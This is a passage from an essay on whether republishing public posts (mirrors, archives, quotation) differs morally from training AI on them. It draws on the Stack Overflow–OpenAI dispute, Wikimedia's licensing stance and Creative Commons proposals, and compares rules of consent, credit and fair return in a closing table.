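Creative Commons first planned to fill the gap with CC signals, a set of preferences that AI developers would follow voluntarily. The people it consulted said that unenforced preferences would change very little, and by April 2026 Creative Commons agreed. It also reported that some supporters of open licensing regard any attempt to control AI beyond what copyright allows as a betrayal, while others think such attempts are essential.

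A month later, Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) set out a different plan. Creative Commons wants AI opt-outs that do not restrict preservation or non-profit research. It is also developing a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and similar bodies set terms for access to a whole collection. These terms might impose conditions on companies that copy in bulk but would impose none on uses in the public interest. Creative Commons worked on the first version of the tool with other open-knowledge groups in Chicago in November 2026 and expects to release it for testing in early 2027.

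### How a republished post leaks into training

Even if every scheme worked as its designers hope, a company could train on a post whose host forbids training, without anyone breaking a rule they could see. Suppose the hobbyist's forum forbids training and allows archiving, and AI companies obey. The mirror copies the pump post, as the forum allows. The mirror's operator has never thought about AI, so his site has no rule against training, and a training crawler collects the post from there.

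Even a notice from the operator welcoming AI companies would not be permission from the hobbyist. In Kant's terms, he has at most a mandate to show her post to readers, and he can't pass on authority that nobody gave him. Keller and Thomson make a similar point about robots.txt. A preference in that file shows only what the server's operator has asked for, and a crawler shouldn't treat it as the author's.

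One participant in the volunteers' discussion, who works on a system called Liccium, raised the same problem about Bluesky. People constantly share and quote posts they have no right to license, so a preference attached only to an account can be lost when someone else copies the post. Liccium tries to attach the preference to a digital fingerprint of the post itself, so that a company could look it up wherever it found a copy.

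The standards draft has a rule for conflicts that could help here. If several statements about the same item disagree, the strictest applies. A developer who already groups near-identical pages to discard duplicates could check the preferences on every copy and drop the whole group if any copy carries a refusal. But the developer can find the forum's refusal only if it has the forum's version. If the forum blocks the crawler entirely, the developer may only ever see the mirror.

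Old copies of a dataset can also stay in circulation after someone withdraws their work. The Stack is a public collection of source code used to train models that write programs, and authors can ask to have their code removed. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on Hugging Face's site, arborelia reported that their code was missing from version 2.1 but still present in version 2.0.1. Hugging Face was still distributing the older version, which its developers had used to train the model StarCoder2.

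### Refusing the archive to stop the training

Authors and publishers who worry that AI companies will get their work from archives can refuse to be archived. In April, Fortune (2026) cited a count of 241 sites that block the Internet Archive's crawler, 23 of them news organisations such as USA Today and the New York Times. By June, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), Nieman Lab had found more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limited the crawler's access. A New York Times spokesperson, quoted in MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*, said the Archive's Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to the paper's content, "including by AI companies".

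There is little evidence that AI companies have taken news articles from the Wayback Machine. In *Over 340 local news outlets block Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, jaredwiener summarizes Nieman Lab's findings and notes that no publisher has confirmed that an AI company took its articles this way. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, says it has controls against large-scale extraction. But publishers can't see the Archive's logs, so they would have trouble confirming such copying even if it were common.

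Training may not be the publishers' only concern. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* observes that news outlets are generally happy to let ProQuest and LexisNexis, which charge for access, index the same articles. So at least some of these publishers seem to object to free republishing. Blocking the Archive hurts researchers most, along with anyone who later wants to know what a paper reported before it went bankrupt or quietly changed a story.

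A programmer who posts as mcc is a better example of how hard it can be to support republishing while opposing AI training. On discovering The Stack, mcc wrote that mirroring open source code, sharing it by torrent, or storing it on microfilm in a seed bank was "the kind of thing I want to encourage". But The Stack's makers suggested people train models on it, which mcc thought violated the licences. mcc expected to opt out, along with many others, and recognised that later archives built on The Stack would then be missing that code. An old project might survive only as long as Microsoft, which owns GitHub, chose to keep it.

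mcc didn't oppose training in principle. Machine transformation of the code was generally welcome, so long as people observed the licence. But even someone this fond of mirrors stopped wanting one when it came with training. An author's likely wishes about a mirror therefore depend partly on what will happen to the copy. If half of the people who would gladly have been archived in 2012 would now refuse because of the leak, an archive that relies on their likely wishes has lost half its support, even though archiving itself hasn't changed.

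Ian Eure, another programmer, had a similar reaction to Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that tries to preserve all publicly available source code. *Concerns/questions around Software Heritage Archive* (Eure, 2024), a mailing list post, said the archive had seemed a good idea until it appeared to be helping to build language models. Eure also thought the archive had mistreated a developer who wanted to change their name, which is a complaint about archiving itself. According to a reply by simon, Eure wanted "absolutely nothing to do with them".

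Simon answered that Eure had published the code as free software, and free software licences let people use a program for purposes its author dislikes. This is a strong answer to an author who wants to veto a use, but a weaker one to Eure's follow-up a month later. Eure complained that Software Heritage had given its archive to Hugging Face, which was producing derived works without attribution and in breach of the licences. Eure had agreed to use for any purpose, but on conditions, and believed that the copies had been passed on without them.

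Refusing wouldn't necessarily have kept the code out. According to Software Heritage's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone can ask it to save a public repository, and an author who wants to be sure no language model uses their code has to make it private. That means giving up readers too, which is the choice the mailing lists faced with their archives.

### Whether the republisher shares responsibility

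Someone who thinks that training AI on people's posts wrongs the people who wrote them must treat it as relevant that a mirror makes training easier. The mirror's operator can share the blame with the AI company despite having trained nothing. If your neighbour trusts you with her spare key and you hang it on your garden gate, she has a complaint against you as well as against the burglar who uses it.

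How strong the complaint is depends on how much difference the mirror makes. Let *p* be the chance that an AI company gets the post from the forum and *q* the chance that it gets it from the mirror. If the two are independent,

added chance of training = *q* × (1 − *p*)

If *q* is 50%, the mirror adds only 5 percentage points when the forum is open to every crawler and *p* is 90%, but 45 when the forum blocks training crawlers and *p* is 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show that an operator bears much more responsibility if he copies from a site that has tried to keep AI companies out, and in that case he has also had fair warning.

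It also matters whether a republisher intends to help AI developers, and how much it helps them. A mirror that is scraped without its operator's knowledge differs from an archive that packages its contents for developers, and from one that sells them. Common Crawl is a difficult case because AI developers are among its best-known users. A defender of the asymmetric stance could excuse it because researchers use it too, much as a hardware shop may sell crowbars even though some buyers are burglars. But if training is as serious a wrong as many of its critics believe, an archive that knows AI developers are among its main users should probably ask how they will use its data.

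The operator of an ordinary mirror can take precautions with little effort. He can copy the original site's refusals into his own robots.txt, block known training crawlers even when the original has no rule against them, and let people read pages without offering the whole collection as one download. He can also delete posts when their authors do. If an AI company asks for permission, he should say he can give it only for his own writing. Someone who quotes two sentences on a blog needs to do almost none of this, because two sentences add so little to a training set.

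Software Heritage instead argues that companies will build models of code whatever archives do, so an archive should use its influence over how they do it. The principles it published in 2023 require models trained on its archive to be open, require developers to identify the training data exactly, and call for ways for authors to exclude their code before training begins, "where possible". These conditions would give mcc and Eure some of what they wanted, since identifying the data makes it easier to credit people. They do much less for an author who would have refused outright. On the likely-wishes argument, the exclusion principle matters most to that author, but it is the only one that allows exceptions.

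An operator who has taken reasonable precautions isn't to blame when a company ignores robots.txt or disguises its crawler, because the company has deceived the operator as well as the author. But that doesn't make the author willing to be copied. mcc was worried about what would happen to the code, so the operator's precautions might not be reason enough to leave it up if a dishonest company can still scrape the mirror.

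## Other grounds for the distinction, tested across cases

Someone can think that training on the hobbyist's post wrongs her for reasons that don't depend on what she would have said if asked. The company may pass on her advice without naming her, make money from it without sharing any, or draw away the people she hoped would read it. She might also object to the combined effect of training on millions of posts like hers, if chatbots drive people away from forums or give a few firms control over what everyone can find out. But a defender of the distinction who relies on one of these complaints has to apply it to mirrors and archives too.

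### Credit

A simple credit rule requires anyone who passes on a person's writing to say who wrote it. The rule is most convincing where authors made credit a condition of reuse. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, publishes its users' posts under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy and adapt the posts, even for money, if they name the author and release any adaptation on the same terms. The operator of a Stack Overflow mirror therefore knows that the authors agreed to copying with credit, which a mirror can easily give but a model can't.

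The site's users had to consider that condition in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), the company would use material from the site to improve its models and show answers inside ChatGPT, with attribution to "the Stack Overflow community". Many users were furious, and ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* traces the anger mainly to a lack of consent. One user promised to delete or deface their answers "one by one".

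Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reports that a user called Ben tried to delete his highest-rated answers. The site doesn't allow that, because it would take knowledge away from the community, so he replaced them with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the answers and suspended his account for seven days. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports Stack Overflow's defence that its terms make all contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to it. The chief executive put the protesters in the "low hundreds" among 100 million users. That comparison makes the revolt look smaller than it was, since most of the 100 million only read the site and had no answers to delete.

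OpenAI was going to use the site's posts, including Ben's answers, to improve its models, and the moderators republished his answers after he had tried to remove them. His wishes about both uses were known. People who think he was wronged both times believe an author may take back what he has posted, so they will have trouble approving of archives that keep deleted pages. The moderators had a decent reason, since other programmers relied on the answers, and archivists give much the same one.

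A middle position suits the asymmetric stance well and doesn't rest on a guess. By posting under the licence, Ben let everyone republish his answers with his name on them, but he never let anyone use them without it. He can't withdraw that permission once other people depend on it. So the moderators were entitled to restore the answers, but OpenAI wasn't entitled to train on them.

The credit argument's weak point is that the attribution condition may not apply to training. In the comments under Travis J's answer in *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI*, a moderator asked where the deal violated the licence. Gantendo, a user, pointed to the attribution requirement and called it "fundamentally incompatible" with language models. In another comment, a user doubted that the deal broke the licence and asked for an argument that might survive in court. That doubt is reasonable, because a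 condition on a permission binds only people who need the permission. If a company needs no more permission to train than a programmer needs to learn from Ben's answer, it may also leave out his name. So the credit argument alone can't show that training without permission is wrong.

A defender could widen the rule so that people owe credit for ideas as well as words. Scholars already follow that rule. Stephanie Decker, a professor of strategy who writes about open-access research, warns of "citation laundering", in which a chatbot's answer omits the source of an idea and a researcher then cites the answer. This harms scholars, whose careers depend on citations. One reader replied that an answer may draw on hundreds of partial sources, so any citations would be representative at best. Another, who doesn't use generative AI, thought that "allowing uses I might not love" had been part of the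 bargain of open access.

The wide rule suits scholarship because human scholars must follow it too. Repair forums have no such custom, and it would be strange to hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a plumber who passes on the same tip. For posts like hers, the credit rule requires anyone who shows her words to name her, but it does not restrict ordinary training.

### Fair return

CmdrShepard, a commenter on the Tom's Hardware article, had a complaint that credit alone wouldn't fix. He said he had answered questions on Stack Overflow for free, for people who had answered his for free. He didn't mind the site putting advertisements next to his answers, but he did mind OpenAI buying them cheaply in bulk to build a service it could charge for indefinitely, when it had never done anything for him for free. This is a little unfair, since ChatGPT had a free version by then. Stated as a general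 rule, his complaint would be that anyone who profits from other people's posts owes something back to them or to the place where they wrote.

This rule applies to the host's own business too. Greenhalgh points out in *Stack Exchange and digital labor* that the company behind Stack Overflow was earning money from his contributions before OpenAI paid for them. CmdrShepard can accept the advertisements because the site gave him a place to ask questions, which a mirror that copies the answers and sells its own advertisements does not.

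Paying each author individually would be impractical. Suppose an AI company set aside $1 billion a year for the people who wrote its training text and divided the money by length. If the training run used 20.7 trillion tokens, the hobbyist's 500 tokens would earn her about 2.4 cents a year, less than the cost of sending the payment. A forum with 100,000 posts of that length would receive about $2,400, which might pay for its server. So the return makes more sense as something owed to the forum than as wages for its members.

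Molly White argues for this kind of return in her 2025 essay *Wait, not like that*. She describes people who give their work away and then dislike how it is used. A Wikipedia editor finds a carefully researched article on sale as an e-book, a photographer finds a freely licensed wildlife picture in a collection of crypto tokens, and a writer learns that a large company has trained a model on freely licensed work. White understands why they think "wait, no, not like that", but she rejects the usual remedies. No licence can rule out every unwelcome use and keep the benefits of being free, and AI companies have trained on works with all rights reserved anyway. Paywalls, registration forms and CAPTCHAs also shut out many of the readers the author wanted.

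White asks whether it matters if a child learns why carbon dioxide traps heat from ChatGPT or from Wikipedia, when the same editor's work lies behind both. She worries that AI companies may depend on projects like Wikipedia while draining their resources. Their crawlers raise the sites' costs, and answers without credit give readers no reason to visit, edit or donate. Her alternative is "yes, like that, but under fair terms". Companies would pay for the load they impose, credit their sources, and leave new people a way to find the project and join it. She would rather secure this through contracts and collective bargaining than through broader copyright, which she thinks would harm creators.

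Under White's rule, a company may train on the pump post if it meets the terms, so her essay does not support the asymmetric stance. The same terms apply to a commercial mirror that burdens the forum's server and hides where its pages came from.

White remarks in passing that a licence forbidding commercial use is "non-free". Downes objects in a reply also headed *Wait, not like that*. He says he always expected companies to exploit free material, and has always defended the non-commercial clause for that reason. White wants to oppose only uses that threaten open access, but Downes answers that commercial use does threaten it, so a non-commercial licence is *more* free than one without restrictions.

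White judges whether a work is free by how many uses its licence allows, and Downes by whether it stays open to everybody. Downes's argument is weak for the e-book, because anyone can still read the Wikipedia article after somebody sells a copy. It is stronger when a commercial product takes away the readers and donations that sustain the original. His clause would also catch a repair blog with one advertisement, even though such a blog threatens nobody. Downes doesn't mind AI bots crawling his own site, and he isn't drawing a line between republishing and training, so a non-commercial rule forbids the for-profit mirror and permits a student's home-made model.

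The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has put fair return into practice. According to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*, it called on AI developers to pay, to credit Wikipedia, and to collect articles through its data service instead of crawling the site. Google had signed up for the service in 2022.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation took a position that nearly reverses the asymmetric stance. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, describes a brief the foundation hopes to file in the New York Times's case against OpenAI. The foundation argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably wasn't. Anyone who reproduces a Wikipedia article should follow its licence, which requires credit and the same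 open terms for the copy. In early November the judge had yet to decide whether to accept the brief. The foundation isn't neutral, since AI companies pay it for access, but Wright (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, notes that a blanket win for those companies could end the licence-based system Wikipedia runs on.

### Competition and damage to shared resources

Illustrators and novelists often complain that a company uses their work to take their customers. Competition alone doesn't wrong anybody, since a second baker may open across the street. The complaint also depends on the claim that the competitor built the rival product out of the work it displaces, as ROSS did with Westlaw's headnotes. A New York Times passage quoted in Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) reports the same worry about Wikipedia, describing AI systems as exploiting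 the encyclopedia "to train its own competitors".

For people who sell their writing, this rule counts against training and even more against a free mirror, while allowing quotation and most archiving. The hobbyist sells nothing, but she can lose the forum if people stop visiting it.

The forum is a shared resource that many people maintain and anyone may use. A rule to protect such resources would forbid uses of public posts that gradually damage the places where people write them. Wikipedia is the clearest example of how this could happen. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026), a Greek summary of a study by Open Future and the Swiss Wikimedia association, describes a cycle that has lasted 25 years. Volunteers write articles, search engines show them, readers arrive, and a small share become editors or donors. The study argues that AI is breaking this cycle, and that control over how people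 produce and check knowledge is also at stake.

Programmers asked 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, a fall of more than 99%. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), a Chinese report, attributes the fall partly to AI tools and partly to the site's own strictness. Moderation tightened from 2014, and nearly half of new users' questions ended up closed or marked down.

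Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which kinds of questions declined first. They sampled 54,600 questions, 30 a day over five years, and had an AI model grade them as basic, intermediate or advanced. Before ChatGPT appeared, basic questions averaged 33% of the total. Three years later they made up about 7%, while advanced questions had risen from 15% to 54%. Basic and intermediate questions declined mainly on subjects the site had already covered heavily.

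These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, so the share of advanced questions can rise even as programmers ask far fewer of them. If the total fell from 1,000 questions a week to 100, for example, basic questions would drop from about 335 to 7 and advanced ones from 150 to 54.

Whether this counts as damage depends on what the questions were for. Jeff Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow, says in Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love* that it's fine for models to intercept common questions. The site always hoped that 98% of programmers would find their answers by searching, without asking. He worries about the communities in which programmers learned from each other, and about where models will find new text if everyone consults a chatbot in private. The company is more optimistic. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it reports that 64% of the developers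 it surveyed visit less often for simple questions, but says developers are also asking more advanced ones and coming to check AI answers.

It is harder to say how much of the damage comes from *training on the posts*. The pattern in the study suggests that models replaced the site most readily on subjects where they had the most of its text to learn from. But popular subjects also have the most manuals, tutorials and blog posts, so a model trained without any Stack Overflow answers might have replaced the site on the same subjects.

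Republishing can weaken a forum too. A mirror that ranks above the original in search results takes readers who might have joined. An archive usually helps by preserving the record after the forum has gone. A chatbot that fetches a page and answers from it can keep people from visiting, whether or not anyone trained a model on that page. The relevant question for a shared resource is whether a use sends people back to it or helps it survive, and both republishing and training can do either.

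### Concentration of power

Some critics care less about any single post than about who ends up controlling knowledge. White fears that a few trillion-dollar companies could become the only gatekeepers of knowledge that volunteers made free. The rule behind this concern would be that a use of public posts is wrong if it concentrates control over knowledge in a few hands.

This rule has support from Creative Commons, which spent two decades encouraging people to share. Its *How to Keep the Internet Human*, published in February 2026, argues that the open movement had come to treat any use that violated no one's property rights as morally acceptable. It suggests four kinds of boundary on reuse: credit, reciprocity, money to sustain the production of knowledge, and bans on some harmful uses. To keep those boundaries from multiplying, it proposes asking whether each one would concentrate power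 further or spread it out. It takes the idea of reciprocity from Molly Van Houweling, who holds that people who extract facts and ideas from others' work must let others do the same with the results. By that principle, an open model would be acceptable, but a closed one would not, nor would a mirror that put a public forum behind a paywall.

The same question can count against requiring permission for training. If every trainer needed permission, large companies like Google could buy it from large platforms like Reddit, but small developers, such as a student with a home computer, couldn't afford it. On LWN, a commenter called bluca argued in a thread started by cypherpunks2 that looser copyright helps everyone because anybody can now train a model at home. Another, called pizza, replied that it benefits only "large-scale takers". Each has a point, since looser copyright gives everyone the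 same freedom but large models are very expensive to train.

Deals between platforms and AI companies may concentrate power without helping the authors. In a statement shared by Cellio (2024), the board of Codidact, a smaller question-and-answer site, said it could not see how such a partnership would benefit its users. Ben might have agreed, since Stack Overflow got the money from his answers and OpenAI got the better model, while he was suspended for a week.

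### Two charges of double standards

People who want to abolish copyright can consistently object to AI training. In the LWN thread, a commenter called Karellen argued that copyright should go, but that until it does, "megacorps" should have to obey it like everyone else. Karellen wants equal treatment, which someone can want without liking the rule, just as someone can oppose a parking rule and still object that the mayor's car never gets a ticket.

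The blog essay *The questions to ask when considering if AI content scraping should qualify* (2024) gives examples of unequal treatment. Publishers sued the Internet Archive, and Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk, faced federal charges until his death in 2013. The author finds it absurd that people now defend AI companies for doing the sort of thing that ruined him. But the complaint would disappear if everybody got the companies' freedom, and the author argues that if AI may read the whole web, people should be able to read, save and repost all of it. This supports republishing, but it doesn't show that training is wrong, and it doesn't let someone who thinks copying is never theft call training theft.

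Python for Engineers' *The Tech Bro's Hypocrisy about AI and IP Theft is Incredible* makes a sharper version of the charge against programmers. When GitHub trained a model on public code, many programmers called it stealing, though most had published under licences that let anyone reuse the code. When companies trained image models on artists' work, the comments the writer saw from programmers were about progress and the silliness of copyright. If the same people held both views, no plausible rule would justify them. The programmers' licences invited reuse and the artists had given no such invitation, so any rule that condemned training on the code would condemn training on the art more strongly. The writer acknowledges that some programmers did take the artists' side.

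Companies face the opposite accusation. Reddit sells AI developers access to its users' posts, yet it forbids commercial firms to collect them in bulk without its approval if they act "with no regard for user rights or privacy". Reddit's concern for users' rights would be more convincing if users had a say in the deals it approves. The main difference between the companies it lets train on posts and those it forbids seems to be that the first group has a contract with Reddit.

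Suppose an AI company trains on the open web without permission, while its terms forbid training rival models on its chatbot's answers. The company could say that its customers agreed to those terms when they signed up, whereas a hobbyist who posts online has no agreement with her readers. That difference is relevant, but the company can claim it only if it respects other people's terms. SourceHut's terms, for example, forbid training. If the company's crawler ignores them, the company is breaking the kind of rule it expects its customers to keep. It also can't defend itself by saying that public text is free for anyone to learn from, because its customers could say the same about its answers.

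### Four rules and nine uses

To compare the rules, suppose that people use the pump post without asking the hobbyist and that the forum attached no licence to it. The likely-wishes rule permits a use if she would probably agree to it. Explicit consent requires that she actually agreed. Credit, in its wide form, requires that people who receive her words *or her advice* can find out that she is the source. Fair return requires whoever uses the post either to make no money from it or to give something back to her or the forum. "Yes" means that the rule permits the use.

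| Use | Likely wishes | Explicit consent | Credit | Fair return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked quotation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uncredited repost | Unclear | No | No | Yes, if unpaid |
| For-profit mirror | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Public archive | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search index | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research dataset | Unclear | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Free open model | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
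| Commercial chatbot | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Chatbot answer that links to its source | Unclear | No | Yes | Depends on visits |

Every entry in the explicit consent column is "no", even for a two-sentence quotation with a link, because she never said that anyone could quote her. Strict consent therefore treats republishing and training alike, but it forbids almost everything people do with posts. If she had written on Stack Overflow, its licence would change the quotation, the mirror and the archive to "yes", while the uncredited repost would stay at "no". So explicit consent can separate republishing from training only when authors or their licences already treat them differently.

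An unpaid repost without the poster's name passes the fair-return rule, because the reposter made nothing from it and so owes her nothing back. This may look wrong because he still owes her credit, but the credit rule covers that.

The research dataset usually fails on credit because careful researchers remove usernames to protect people, as the researchers who studied teenagers' Reddit posts did. A credit rule would count this precaution against them unless it made an exception for people who would rather stay anonymous. The rule's result for the for-profit mirror is just as awkward, since a site can cover a user's post with advertisements, never answer her e-mails, and still pass by leaving her username at the top.

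The free open model meets the standard of fair return because she, her forum and anyone else can download it, though she may not own a computer that can run it. Her likely wishes about it are unclear because the survey questions were mostly about companies.

A single chatbot reply can fall into two rows. The model may draw on its training to explain how a shaft seal wears, without crediting anyone, and then fetch her page and link to it for the size of the part. The link gives credit, but whether it gives a fair return depends on how many people follow it, because the forum loses visitors who read the answer and never click. For a Wikipedia article, the foundation would also expect the reproduced passage to stay under the same open licence, which a link doesn't ensure.

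Requiring credit comes closest to matching the asymmetric stance. It permits quotation, mirrors and archives and forbids both kinds of model. Supporters would have to give up uncredited reposts, which many would gladly do. But requiring credit forbids the models only under the wide rule, which a plumber also breaks if he never mentions where he learned about seals. Under the narrow rule, which applies only to people who show her words, both kinds of model are allowed unless they recite her post, so credit no longer separates republishing from training.

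Fair return forbids the for-profit mirror and the commercial chatbot but permits the archive and the open model, so it doesn't separate republishing from training. The grounds left out of the table give similarly mixed results. For someone who sells her writing, the competition rule counts most heavily against a free mirror. A rule against concentrated power counts heavily against a large company's closed model but only lightly against a student's, and a rule protecting shared resources favours whatever keeps the forum alive.

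The choice of examples may therefore explain some of the stance's appeal. Many people who hold it seem to be comparing a non-profit archive with a very large company's chatbot. Every rule in the table favours the archive in that comparison, except explicit consent, which forbids both. But the fair-return rule favours the model when a small one that anyone can download is compared with a mirror site full of advertisements.
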